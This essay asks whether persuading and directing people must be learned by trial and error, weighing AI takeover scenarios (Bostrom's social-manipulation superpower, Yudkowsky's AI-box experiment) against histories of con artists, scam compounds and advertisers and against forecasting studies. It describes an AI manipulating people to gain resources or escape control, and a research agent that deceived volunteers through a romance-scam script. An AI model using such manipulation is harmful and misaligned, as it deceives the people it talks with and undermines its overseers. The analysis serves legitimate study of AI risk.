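# Whether persuading and directing people must be learned by trial and error

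## The claim that intelligence needs experiments, applied to influencing people

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word as a criticism in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the idea of a technological Singularity, in which a machine smarter than any human builds a smarter one still, and so on, until machines solve within days problems that people have failed to solve for centuries. Kelly objected that such a machine would have plenty of thoughts but few results, because knowledge of the physical world comes from experiments, which are slow.

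Whether influencing people also requires experiments is a separate question. It matters because in many accounts of how an AI could gain power, the AI persuades people to do things early on. If skill at influence comes only from trial and error, even a very intelligent AI would have to practise on people first, but if the skill comes with intelligence, the AI could be formidable in its first conversation.

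### Kelly's argument

Kelly disputes a story that Singularity enthusiasts told. In the story, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out protein design within hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better tiny machines. Kelly says that not much would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

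Kelly thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. Singularity advocates wrote in an essay that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties given a few hundred years to think, which treats thought as the only thing in short supply. Kelly replies that thinking may be a small part of science and that the larger part is getting data: "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading every existing paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the answer. Nor could anyone come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by studying the records of all past nuclear fission experiments.

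Experiments also take as long as the thing under study takes, however fast the researcher thinks. Kelly calls this calendar time. Cells have a metabolism, so an experiment on ageing cells has to wait for them to age. Particle physics needs a collider, and until someone builds it, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new.

Kelly argues that computer simulation doesn't remove the need for slow experiments. In 2008 he argued that somebody has to test a simulation against the thing it simulates, which takes calendar time. He went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A simulation of a body that included every molecule in every cell would, he argued, run slower than the body does.

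He concedes that a very intelligent AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly, and would ask questions no human would ask. He also grants that rough simulations help narrow down which experiments are worth doing. In the later essay, he acknowledges that he could be wrong about the whole scenario, which he gives a low but nonzero probability.

The argument claims that some facts can be learned only by trial, however good the reasoning, and that a trial takes as long as the process it tests. Both claims seem to hold for an ageing cell. With people, a trial can be necessary without being slow. Someone decides in a few seconds whether to open an email, although how they vote can't be observed until election day.

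Kelly does not discuss persuasion. His examples are cells, colliders and fusion. The 2017 essay mostly reuses them, but adds that inventing new kinds of minds will itself take trial and error. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) divides intelligence into book knowledge, a sense of the world and continuous learning, and describes the sense of the world in terms of how things bounce and flow. It mentions people mainly as pedestrians in the footage used to train Tesla's cars to drive. Others have extended the claim to influence, and Kelly's own argument doesn't settle whether they are right.

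### Why the extension matters

If Kelly is right, an AI that needs quick results cannot rely on laboratory experiments, but it could still use words to influence people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists them as amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. Social manipulation stands out because it needs so little equipment. An AI with no money, staff or hardware could in principle manipulate people into providing them, and the same skill could help it escape human control.

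Some people who worry about AI have also moved away from the kind of story that Kelly attacked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he has mostly stopped talking about self-replicating nanomachines ordered from a biology lab. He still thinks they are rather likely, but the claims are hard to justify and opponents use them to dismiss everything else. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz (2026) prefers to argue from abilities that humans already have, and uses persuasion as a worked example of an ability that people wrongly expect advanced AI to lack. His argument therefore depends more on persuasion than the older stories did.

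Arguments that rely on an AI's ability to persuade people may rely on it too heavily if persuasion takes many trials to learn. The AI would need an audience before it had any influence, and it would have to spend time on early attempts that were mostly bad and that somebody might notice.

### Persuading, directing and the feedback loop

It is clearer to separate persuading, which means changing what people believe, from directing, which means getting people to act, repeatedly and together. In ordinary usage, "persuasion" covers both. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, counts it as persuasion when a system gets people to buy products, watch videos or click on search results, though none of these requires them to change their minds about much. A campaigner may persuade ten thousand residents that a dam is unsafe and still not get fifty of them to a meeting. An employer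 directs a whole staff, even though some of them think the company's plans are foolish.

Directing people can therefore rely on things other than belief. A contributor to *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a thread on LessWrong (a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place), observes that you can get people to do something without convincing them that it is good. Finding out what they fear or want to hide may be enough. Some people disagree about superhuman persuasion only because they define it differently. A commenter on *The Three AI Pills* believed for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, because they pictured ordinary talk that somehow compels agreement. They changed their mind when a friend pointed out that people who use the term also count bribery, blackmail and deception.

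In both cases, learning by trial is a feedback loop. For example, a charity that wants more donations writes two opening lines for its appeal (the variants). It sends each to a random half of its mailing list (the audience) and counts the money that comes in over a week (the measurement). Then it keeps the line that raised more and writes a new one to compete with it (the selection), and the loop begins again.

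The loop can go wrong at any of these points. All the variants may be poor, so the charity finds only the best of a poor set. The mailing list may consist of old donors, who respond to things that strangers don't. The charity may use a proxy measure, a quick result such as a click, in place of the result that matters. And if the audience is small, the chosen variant may have done best by luck.

The speed of trial and error depends on its slowest step, which is usually measuring the result. If measurement takes an hour, a learner can in principle complete 8,760 rounds in a year, whereas a politician learning from national elections held every four years gets perhaps ten in a long career. A larger audience lets the learner test more variants at once, but each new round still has to wait for the results of the last.

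There are roughly four answers to whether influencing people is like Kelly's cells. They differ on whether trial and error is necessary, what it requires, and how much can be learned from it.

### Influence needs practice, and practice on people is expensive

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a vast amount of text. Its developers then train it further, partly with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people will rate a reply. On this first view, neither stage gives the language model practice at influencing people. It becomes very good at predicting what people say and believe, but learning how a particular listener will respond to a particular move requires making the move and observing the result.

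A developer could give its models the missing practice by having them try to persuade other AI systems. This is cheap, but the models might learn tricks that work only on machines. The developer could instead pay many people to talk with the models, and pay again for each round of training. If no one finds a good substitute for people, AI systems could stay socially clumsy long after they excel at subjects where a computer can check the answer.

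Measuring persuasion may be the hardest part. Another commenter under *The Three AI Pills* argues that there is no scalable way to tell how persuasive a particular reply was, and that social media reach is not an adequate substitute. Developers improve a model by rewarding what scores well, so training can't improve a skill that nobody can score. The commenter doesn't think models pick up the skill just from reading text, either. They think this explains why AI persuasion has, in their view, not improved since about late 2024, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans.

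An older idea behind this is that some knowledge can't be put into words. A reader's comment at Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of laboratory equipment that other labs can't get to work until someone from the original lab flies out and shows them how. If charm is like that, books about it leave out the important part. Kelly's recent writing gives this view some support, though it doesn't mention persuasion. In *Three Modes of Cognition* he says that the language models of February 2026 forget a correction by the next conversation. A salesman with the same limitation would not improve much from his failed pitches.

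### General intelligence and the written record suffice

The opposite view is that influencing people doesn't require practice, or at least not practice beforehand. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who took up the question in 2002. People kept suggesting to him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it in a computer and let it communicate only by text. The standard reply, as he later put it in *Shut up and do the impossible*, is that humans are not secure systems, and a superintelligence would simply persuade someone to let it out.

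Sceptics said they could not imagine what words would make them let an AI out, so Yudkowsky proposed a test, the AI-box experiment. He would play the AI, a sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and the two would talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. He ran it twice that year, promising the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they held out, and both let him out. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the AI's player may not offer real money, make real threats or win by a verbal trick. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none.

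If a human of ordinary speed can persuade someone who has resolved to say no, then a mind that thinks faster and better should do so more reliably. The rules keep everything but the outcome secret, so we don't know how Yudkowsky did it, and he calls the results strictly anecdotal. The test also requires only a single act from the gatekeeper, so it is nothing like directing a group over months. And two hours of chat contain a lot of feedback, since every reply shows how the last remark was received. A defender of this answer needn't claim that an AI could persuade someone without feedback, only that it wouldn't need earlier attempts on other people.

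Several arguments support the claim that intelligence would be enough. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from a broad definition of intelligence. It objects to the stereotype of the clever person who lacks charisma, because charisma comes from the brain just as engineering talent does. When Yudkowsky and Soares worry about artificial intelligence, they use "intelligence" to mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. On that definition, an AI with poor social skills is just not very intelligent yet. Bostrom's argument depends less on definition. An AI might start with uneven skills, but if it is good enough at AI research, it can build the ones it lacks. *Superintelligence* therefore describes all other intellectual abilities as within such an AI's "indirect reach".

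Another argument is that better thinkers need less evidence. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth with an average IQ of 140, where astronomers see stars begin to change brightness and the changes turn out to be a transmission. According to a later summary, the moral is that a large enough team of able people could derive something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely wasteful of it in absolute terms.

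*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest reply to Kelly, makes a similar case from psychology. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* argues that any conclusion requires some minimum of information, which falls as the thinker improves, and gives modelling someone's psychology as one example. Applied to influence, the argument is that humanity has already run the trials. Centuries of speeches, sermons, sales manuals, court transcripts and online quarrels are on record, often with some sign of how the audience reacted, and a good enough reader could learn from them without repeating the experiments. Kelly partly agrees. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?* (2026) he says that human writing contains human thinking, which language models have managed to extract, although he doubts that this will yield every kind of intelligence.

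Mowshowitz states the position most bluntly, saying he cannot understand why anyone would expect an advanced AI to stay relatively unpersuasive, unless they think AI will not get much more capable than it already is. He argues that such an AI would think much faster than its target, have far more information, and notice every small reaction, including body language if it had a camera. It could combine the skills of many human persuaders, and if the job needed a human presence, it could direct a person through an earpiece.

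### Trials are needed, but online they are nearly free

A third group of people can fully agree with Kelly that intelligence needs experiments but disagree with him about the pace. *Think Twice* accepts that science requires experiments but says we can get more out of them by running them faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and by choosing informative ones. Its example of parallel work is a robotic drug-screening system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might choose its experiments well enough to learn from ten what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out.

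This argument looks stronger for people than it did for cells, because much of what's needed to run the experiments already exists. Political campaigns and advertisers use focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests, which show each person one of two or more versions at random and compare what people do. An AI system could both write the versions and analyse the results. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, and some of its users say outright when an argument has convinced them.

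Language models also make measurement easier, because they can estimate from a conversation what once took a survey to learn, such as a person's political outlook. Past propagandists learned from late, noisy signals, if they learned at all. A system with records of millions of conversations could discover that a certain kind of person tends to give in when one topic comes up first and the main request comes a week later. Most variations on that sequence would fail, so finding one that works takes more time and data than any human persuader has.

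People who take this view don't have to expect a sudden leap in persuasive skill. Small gains, such as a message that spreads 10% better than its rivals or a request that succeeds 30% more often, are valuable in politics and commerce, and trial and error can keep producing them as long as there are people to test on.

### Cheap trials teach only small things

The fourth answer is that online tests, though fast and nearly free, may not teach the skills that bring power. Kelly's remark that simulations run faster than reality by leaving something out was not about people, but it fits rather well here. A test that finishes in an hour leaves out everything that happens afterward. It can show which subject line gets an email opened, but not whether the reader will still agree next spring or will join other people in taking a risk for the sender. Those outcomes appear late and under conditions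 that don't repeat.

Testing messages helps less with directing people than with persuading them, because a group's obedience depends on more than the quality of the messages it receives. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* observes that the most politically powerful people are not the most intelligent, and suggests that people can only partly transfer their power to someone else. Voters may also have good reason to avoid a brilliant schemer and choose someone whose intentions they can check. A commenter on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that power goes to those best placed to direct collective behaviour, and that history and complicated social dynamics determine who they are. If so, A/B testing messages would help only modestly, because it can't supply the office, the reputation or the years of favours. The commenter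 adds that groups with more collective intelligence generally get their way, so an AI might still gain power by working through an organisation.

In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion and in under ten years, using existing construction technology. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said no, because he found it unrealistic that AI systems would reform California's environmental law and then pass tens of billions of dollars cleanly through the state's government. Mowshowitz's answer was essentially yes, if the AI was persuasive enough, but he thought it would incidentally take over at least the government of California. Someone who holds the fourth answer would ask what the AI had practised on, since California has only one government and the trial could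 not be repeated.

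## How con artists, advertisers and politicians refined their methods

Long before messages could be tested on computers, some people who made a living by influencing strangers left records of how they got better at it. Con artists explained their trade to a linguist who was collecting their slang. Advertisers wrote textbooks, partly to attract clients. Politicians left memoirs and remarks to reporters, which are thinner evidence. People in all three trades learned from feedback, but they were sometimes discovering a method and sometimes learning to perform an existing one. A newcomer can read about a method someone else discovered, but may still have to practise performing it. These histories may therefore give less support than they seem to for the view that influence takes practice.

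### From the street to the big store

David Maurer, a professor of linguistics at the University of Louisville, published *The Big Con* in 1940 and revised it in 1974 as *The American Confidence Man*. He said he found out who the good professional con artists were, got their help and worked with them much as an anthropologist works with a tribe. His account is therefore detailed, but it comes almost entirely from people who had succeeded.

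Earlier swindlers worked in the street, with card tricks such as three-card monte. A trick took minutes, and the swindler knew at once whether it had worked. But earnings depended on who walked past, and sometimes on whether a passing policeman could be bribed, according to a history of Denver's con men in CrimeReads. Around 1870 Ben Marks opened a shop in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that sold household goods for a dollar each. The goods drew people in, and the back room held a card game or some other swindle. Swindlers in many other cities copied the idea. They paid "ropers" a commission to bring in customers and paid the police to leave them alone.

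The shop solved the problem of finding victims, but angry customers now knew where to find the swindler. A victim could also still lose only the cash in his pocket. Between about 1900 and 1920, crews across the country found a way to get the rest of his money by building what Maurer calls a big store. This was a fake betting room or broker's office in which crew members played all the clerks and customers. The mark, or intended victim, won a little at first and then left to raise as much money as he could. The play lasted days or weeks, and afterwards the crew took down the store and put the equipment away. According to CrimeReads, the takings reached five and six figures.

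Each of these steps fixed something that had gone wrong in the one before, which is what trial and error would produce. But getting from Marks's shop to the big store took at least thirty years, and the swindlers varied the whole swindle, changing where it happened, who took part and how long it lasted. If one play took two weeks, a crew working all year could finish only 26, as many as a street trickster could get through in a day or two. So the crews can't have refined the big con by running lots of versions and counting how often each one worked.

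Con artists got most of their feedback during the con itself. Maurer describes the "inside man", who kept the mark under control, as the star of a carefully rehearsed play and also a playwright who made up lines as he went. Someone who spends two weeks with one mark can correct a mistake the next day. This is closer to the feedback within one of Yudkowsky's AI-box conversations than to an advertiser's test.

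A failed con could end in arrest, so the crews spent heavily to reduce that risk. Lou Blonger, who ran the Denver operation, had corrupted officials from the jails to the mayor's office. When a victim complained, the police failed to find anybody, and if he led them to the fake stock exchange, the crew had already emptied it. Crews chose tourists because robbing locals would have annoyed the police, and they counted on most victims being too ashamed to complain. These precautions let the crews keep practising, though they weren't persuasion themselves, and somebody who copied the crews' patter without the bribes would probably not have lasted long.

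Con artists mostly learned from one another. In a big store, the minor players were in effect apprentices, who learned their lines and took their cues from the inside man. Leading con men from all over the country came to Denver every summer. They also shared a vocabulary with a word for each role and stage, so a roper from Chicago could presumably join a crew in Denver and know what came next. By 1920 Philip Van Cise, Denver's district attorney, had broken up enough small stock-market swindles to know that they all followed one script with minor variations. This suggests that most con men didn't experiment, but inherited a method that worked and practised performing it.

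### Choosing whom to persuade

A roper's job began with finding out whether a stranger came from out of town and had money. Some of what looks like skill at persuasion is skill at choosing targets, and one famous type of scam seems to consist almost entirely of this.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) why scammers send emails about West African fortunes that most people find comical. He treats the scammer as having to separate people who will eventually pay from those who won't. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to put time and effort into each person who replies, and, as Daniel Simons explained on a WNYC Studios programme, some of them would never send any money.

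To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a scammer sends a million emails, that each reply costs $20 of working time, and that each victim pays $2,000. A believable email draws 10,000 replies, 50 of them from people who will pay, so the scammer takes in $100,000, spends $200,000 and loses $100,000. A ridiculous email draws only 300 replies, but 30 of them come from people who will pay, so the scammer takes in $60,000, spends $6,000 and makes $54,000. In a passage that Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes, Herley expects that less outlandish wording in real emails would likewise bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but less profit.

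In Herley's model, scammers also have trouble learning by trial when suitable victims are rare. Herley calculates that if these victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. The scammer can then make money only by recognising good targets, but can learn to recognise them only by finding many victims. The absurd email avoids this problem because good targets identify themselves by answering it.

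Bitdefender, a security company, describes the emails as carefully crafted to do this. Herley's model shows only that an absurd email can pay better, and a scammer could have kept the wording that made money without knowing why it worked. Trial and error can leave people with a method they don't understand, and can also make them look more persuasive than they are. In the invented example, a tenth of the people who answer the ridiculous email go on to pay, but that is only 3 in every 100,000 who received it.

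### Scam compounds and their playbooks

Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia have since begun selecting and persuading victims on an industrial scale. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone by text message over weeks or months, then draws them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them forced into the job by traffickers, and 30 held more senior positions.

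In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the people made the first contact and built the friendship, mostly through scripted conversation. The other 13% handled the theft, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues' summary gives the 87% as a figure for scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for that. The arrangement does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

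These organisations have written down much of what an old con man kept in his head. A new worker gets weeks of training and then follows a playbook, often by copying and pasting, so the job demands little social skill. Team leaders and managers revise the scripts. In the first few conversations the worker gathers basic facts about the person, and the team then decides whether to continue, dropping people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. The absurd email did this sorting without any labour, whereas the compounds need workers to do it, though coercing them keeps the expense low.

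Scam syndicates use scripts and beginners for early conversations because a failed conversation loses them almost nothing. The workers do suffer, since managers threaten violence over missed quotas. Once a victim trusts the scammer enough to invest, weeks of work are at stake, so the low-level worker has to hand the victim over to a senior specialist. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this last stage needs improvisation and a close reading of the victim's resistance, and that it matters too much to delegate to a machine.

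From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they spoke to in that period reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, adjust the tone of a message or draft a reply. Some managers had begun sharing collections of prompts that had worked well. Nobody described a scam that ran entirely without people. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for that much AI.

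Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the friendship stage. Twenty-two volunteers recruited from around a university completed the experiment. For a week, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were people. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that added delays and typing errors. Both partners worked from a seven-day plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, by a margin that chance would produce only about seven times in a thousand if both partners inspired equal trust.

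The result on the apps is weaker than the percentages make it look, because only ten people obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. Unless all four also obeyed the AI, chance would produce a gap that lopsided more than one time in twenty. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, and some people may just have preferred the tool. The human partners were recruits from the university with six hours' training, so the trial doesn't show that an AI can beat a practised con artist.

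The study is more informative about playbooks. The AI had not practised on earlier victims, and the researchers had tried out their set-up on only four people. But the AI had a plan distilled from other people's trials, and it did at least as well as human beginners who had the same plan. Somebody had to run those trials, but apparently the AI didn't have to run them itself. Much of its advantage may have come from patience. Volunteers described it as a good listener who was always pleasant, and they sent it most of their messages.

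### Keyed coupons

Advertisers refined their methods by recording the response to each advertisement. They did this mainly with keyed coupons, which readers cut out and posted to get a sample or a booklet. Each advertisement's coupon carried a different code, so advertisers could count the replies each one brought in. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), Claude Hopkins warned against relying on that count alone, because some advertisements attract many people who never buy. He judged advertisements by what it cost to win a customer or a dollar of sales.

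In *My Life in Advertising*, Hopkins (1927) describes a client who sold a five-dollar article by post and paid 85 cents in advertising for every reply. Hopkins's agency wrote a new advertisement, which the client rejected because it looked so unattractive. A rival agency produced a larger and more alluring one, and replies to it cost $14.20 each, nearly three times the price of the article. The client then tried the advertisement he had rejected, and replies cost 41 cents. Compared with the original 85 cents, this saved about $110,000 a year on 250,000 replies. If the story is accurate, the client had ranked the two new advertisements in the wrong order, even though replies to one cost about 35 times as much as replies to the other. Hopkins thought such mistakes were normal, and wrote that people who sell by post often find their judgement wrong nine times in ten.

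Hopkins tested advertising for goods sold in shops by comparing towns. He would advertise a new product in four or five of them, at a cost of $3,000 to $5,000, and see whether people who tried it bought it again. For one food company, he tried more than fifty plans in five years. Every so often one of them beat the best so far, and the last winner cut the cost of selling by 75%. Prices and competitors must also have changed over those years, but they are unlikely to explain all of a fourfold improvement. This is stronger evidence for trial and error than any life story, because he was comparing plans for the same company.

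Experience with one product could mislead Hopkins on the next. The word "free" drew readers to food advertisements, but when he put a free offer at the top of advertisements for Pepsodent toothpaste, results fell to a quarter. He concluded that people expected advice about hygiene to come from scientists, not traders. Although he had almost thirty years in the business by then, he says one series he wrote for Pepsodent would have wrecked the company within three months if the coupon returns hadn't shown that it was failing. He keyed hundreds of Pepsodent advertisements so that he could trace replies to each one, saw the figures every week and seldom spent much on a mistake.

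The directors of Quaker Oats made the opposite mistake and trusted an earlier test too much. Households in a few towns had tried a two-minute oatmeal and disliked its unfamiliar flavour. When somebody proposed a version that cooked in three to five minutes, most directors voted against it because the previous one had failed. Hopkins persuaded them to test it anyway, and about 90% of users preferred it to the ordinary kind.

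Advertisers passed their results on more systematically than con artists did. Agencies kept records of what each campaign had brought in, so the knowledge stayed when an employee left. Some of it was published early. Shryer's *Analytical Advertising* (1912) devotes many chapters to the records of particular businesses, including one that covered four years. Hopkins wrote his autobiography so that others could "start far up the heights I scaled". Yet he ends the Pepsodent chapter by warning against relying on judgement or experience. His aim and his warning are compatible if readers can learn from a book what is worth trying, but not which of those things will work for a new product.

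Hopkins had a commercial reason to praise testing, because his book also advertised agencies like his. His claim that averages from a small test "always hold" on a large scale can't be right. He is more believable when he admits defeat. He found that getting someone to start eating oatmeal cost more than that person would repay in a lifetime. He put the cost of converting someone to the toothbrush at $15 or more, and he had never known an advertiser to change people's habits at a profit. So he aimed his Quaker Oats advertisements at people who already ate oatmeal. From about the best feedback available in his day, he learned, among other things, to look for people who needed very little persuading.

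### Split runs and luck

When Hopkins compared results from different towns, differences between the towns could explain part of what he found. A split run avoids this problem because the publisher prints two versions of an advertisement in the same issue, each in half the copies. The advertising executive David Ogilvy, who credits the invention to Richard Stanton, writes in *Ogilvy on Advertising* that he preferred split runs to interviews because readers see the promise in a real advertisement rather than in an artificial conversation. But he adds that a split run can compare only two headlines at a time.

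John Caples, a copywriter who made his name with such tests, gives a well-known example in *Tested Advertising Methods*. Changing "repair" to "fix" in a headline about cars raised the response by 20%. Caples doesn't say how many people replied, which makes the result hard to interpret. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 100 replies versus 120 almost one time in five, but a gap as large as 1,000 versus 1,200 less than one time in ten thousand.

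The editors of two farm papers in Iowa and Wisconsin published results from tests they ran between 1947 and 1960. *What Kind of Illustration?* describes the tests, and *Using Research in Farm Publications*, a chapter of the same book, explains that each version's score came from a sample of 100 men. An advertisement for alfalfa seed scored 32% with one big picture and 9% with five small ones, a far larger difference than chance would explain. But making the picture in an article taller raised the score only from 60% to 72%, and with samples that small, the increase may have been due to chance.

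The editors also had a rule that photographs beat drawings. They knew one notable exception, a tractor advertisement where the drawing won by 47 to 39, and they suggested that its heavy lines had helped. With 100 men on each side, chance would produce a gap like that about one time in four, so the result may have been luck. The chapter ends with a list of rules for other editors, such as that a big picture is worth three small ones. Anyone who learns from a list like this picks up some chance results as well as real discoveries.

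Advertisers could learn some things faster than others. Hopkins could tell from coupons within a week which headline people responded to, but finding out whether a new product would last took much longer. Sponsor (1951), an advertising trade magazine, reported that test campaigns usually ran for three to six months. Researchers considered this far too short and wanted nine months to a year, because first purchases were misleadingly encouraging and only repeat purchases showed whether people liked the product. Advertisers often stopped sooner because every extra month cost money and gave competitors more time to respond.

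### Politicians in front of live audiences

A politician must wait until election day for the vote count, but a live audience shows within seconds roughly how well a line has worked by laughing, clapping or falling silent.

Ronald Reagan spoke to live audiences for years before he ran for office. From 1954 to 1962 he presented a television drama series for General Electric and toured the company's factories to speak to the staff. By his own estimate he met about 250,000 of them. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Reagan recalls that he began with stories about Hollywood. When he talked about the government's interference in the film business, people came up afterwards to complain about interference in their own lines of work. He added their examples to later talks, and over the years political material replaced the Hollywood stories.

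In October 1964 Reagan gave a version of the talk on national television in support of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. It raised about a million dollars and made Reagan a political figure almost overnight. Although it was the most thoroughly rehearsed speech of the campaign, it doesn't seem to have helped Goldwater much, and he lost in a landslide a week later. In 1966 Reagan was elected governor of California.

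The factory tours gave Reagan nearly ideal practice. If a joke was weak, he had a dull few minutes in front of people who wouldn't talk to the next factory's workers, and he could drop it the following day. But the audiences also influenced him. He was a Democrat when the tours began and a registered Republican by the time they ended, and he described those years as a kind of education. He may have kept material because he had come to believe it as well as because it went over well, and nobody can now separate the two.

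Donald Trump has described the same process more bluntly. In 2016 he told rally crowds that he had disliked the phrase "drain the swamp" at first but kept it because they cheered it. His taste was as poor a guide as that of Hopkins's client, and the crowds corrected it. Early that year he told the editorial board of *The New York Times* that when a crowd seemed to be getting bored, he would mention the wall he planned to build on the Mexican border. Joshua Green's *Devil's Bargain* (2017) traces the wall to advisers who wanted something to remind Trump to talk about immigration. Rally crowds consist mostly of supporters, though, so their cheers show what excites supporters but can't show what would change the mind of somebody who stayed at home.

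Dial testing deals with part of this problem by letting the researcher choose the audience. A few dozen people, often undecided voters, watch a speech or an advertisement and turn dials to show approval or disapproval. Their responses produce a line that rises and falls with every phrase. Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, built much of his career on such sessions and helped popularise "death tax" as a name for the tax on inherited estates. A dial gives a faster and finer reading than applause, but it still records only how people feel about a phrase when they hear it. Modern campaigns can also show an advertisement to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, which gives them a comparison that applause and dials don't provide.

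### How much the practice explains

Successful persuaders practised a great deal, but this doesn't show that practice made them successful, because we seldom hear from people who practised as much and failed. Suppose 1,000 advertisers with no skill each launch ten products, and every product has an even chance of success. On average, about one advertiser will succeed all ten times, and his account is the one publishers will want. Hopkins says that a hundred other toothpaste makers had failed because they clung to theories and didn't check their results. He may be right, but he knew far less about their methods than about his own.

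The coupon counts depend less on who survived to write a book. They show that two advertisements for the same thing could draw enormously different responses, and that a trial found the better one when experienced people had picked the worse. They don't show that Hopkins became much better at picking. By his own account, after nearly thirty years he could still write a series of advertisements that would have been ruinous if he hadn't been counting coupons. Testing seems to have improved his advertisements more than his judgement. If that is typical, a newcomer who can test has less need of a veteran's instincts, but has to keep testing.

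A newcomer could learn the general methods from the written record, but not every part of the job. Con artists passed a single script around the country, the compounds train strangers in weeks, and the AI in the romance-baiting trial worked from a plan that other people had refined. But a newcomer could not get Denver's bribed policemen from a book, or learn from one how toothpaste buyers would react to the word "free". Even someone who knew every method would still need to watch how the particular person responded.

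The record also covers successes better than failures. Maurer sought out good professionals, so his readers learn how a big con goes when it works, but much less about how often a mark got suspicious and left. Advertisers had little reason to publish the campaigns that lost them clients. An AI that learned persuasion from sources like these would know many techniques but might well overestimate how often they work.

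## Whether persuasion can be predicted without a trial

If thought could replace experiment, someone who understood an audience well enough could predict which of two messages would persuade it better without testing either. Hopkins couldn't do this reliably for toothpaste, but that is one man's account of his own career. Researchers have since tested how well large numbers of professional message writers, and more recently language models, can make such predictions.

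### Political professionals and 172 messages

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 messages on 21 political issues for *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). The messages came from real campaigning, such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One message supported legal cannabis by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans were in favour.

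The researchers measured each message's persuasive effect by randomly assigning 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then comparing readers' opinions on those issues with non-readers'. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict these effects. Of the practitioners, 91% said they had been directly involved in developing messages.

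The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how much the messages would persuade people, and once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Highly experienced practitioners did no better than other practitioners, and neither did people who called themselves experts on the issue.

Some of the forecasters' apparent errors may be due to noise in the experiment. It produced 67,215 observations, so fewer than 400 people on average read each message, even if the control group is counted among the readers. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, and one message is truly one point better than another, samples of that size would rank the two correctly only about two times in three. A perfect forecaster would seem to be wrong the rest of the time. Such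 noise shrinks an expert's measured lead over the public, but it shouldn't hide a large lead, because practitioners made more than 20,000 predictions.

The choice of messages also made the task hard. Campaigners had already used all 172, so somebody had presumably thrown out the worst drafts. Practitioners may be able to tell usable messages from hopeless ones without being able to rank the usable ones. The study covers only short texts that people read once in a survey. A consultant may know which line a particular candidate can deliver without sounding false, but that knowledge wouldn't help with these predictions.

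### How far general rules go

A persuader could follow rules from research instead of relying on instinct. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics, and whether to stress what people stand to gain or to lose. For a typical choice, the correlation between using the better version and persuading people was about 0.10. If half the readers do what a message asks, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% comply after the better version and 45% after the worse.

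Campaigns can't count on gaining ten points, though many would be delighted to. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the next study's result would probably fall. These intervals included both positive and negative values, so the version that does better on average will sometimes do worse.

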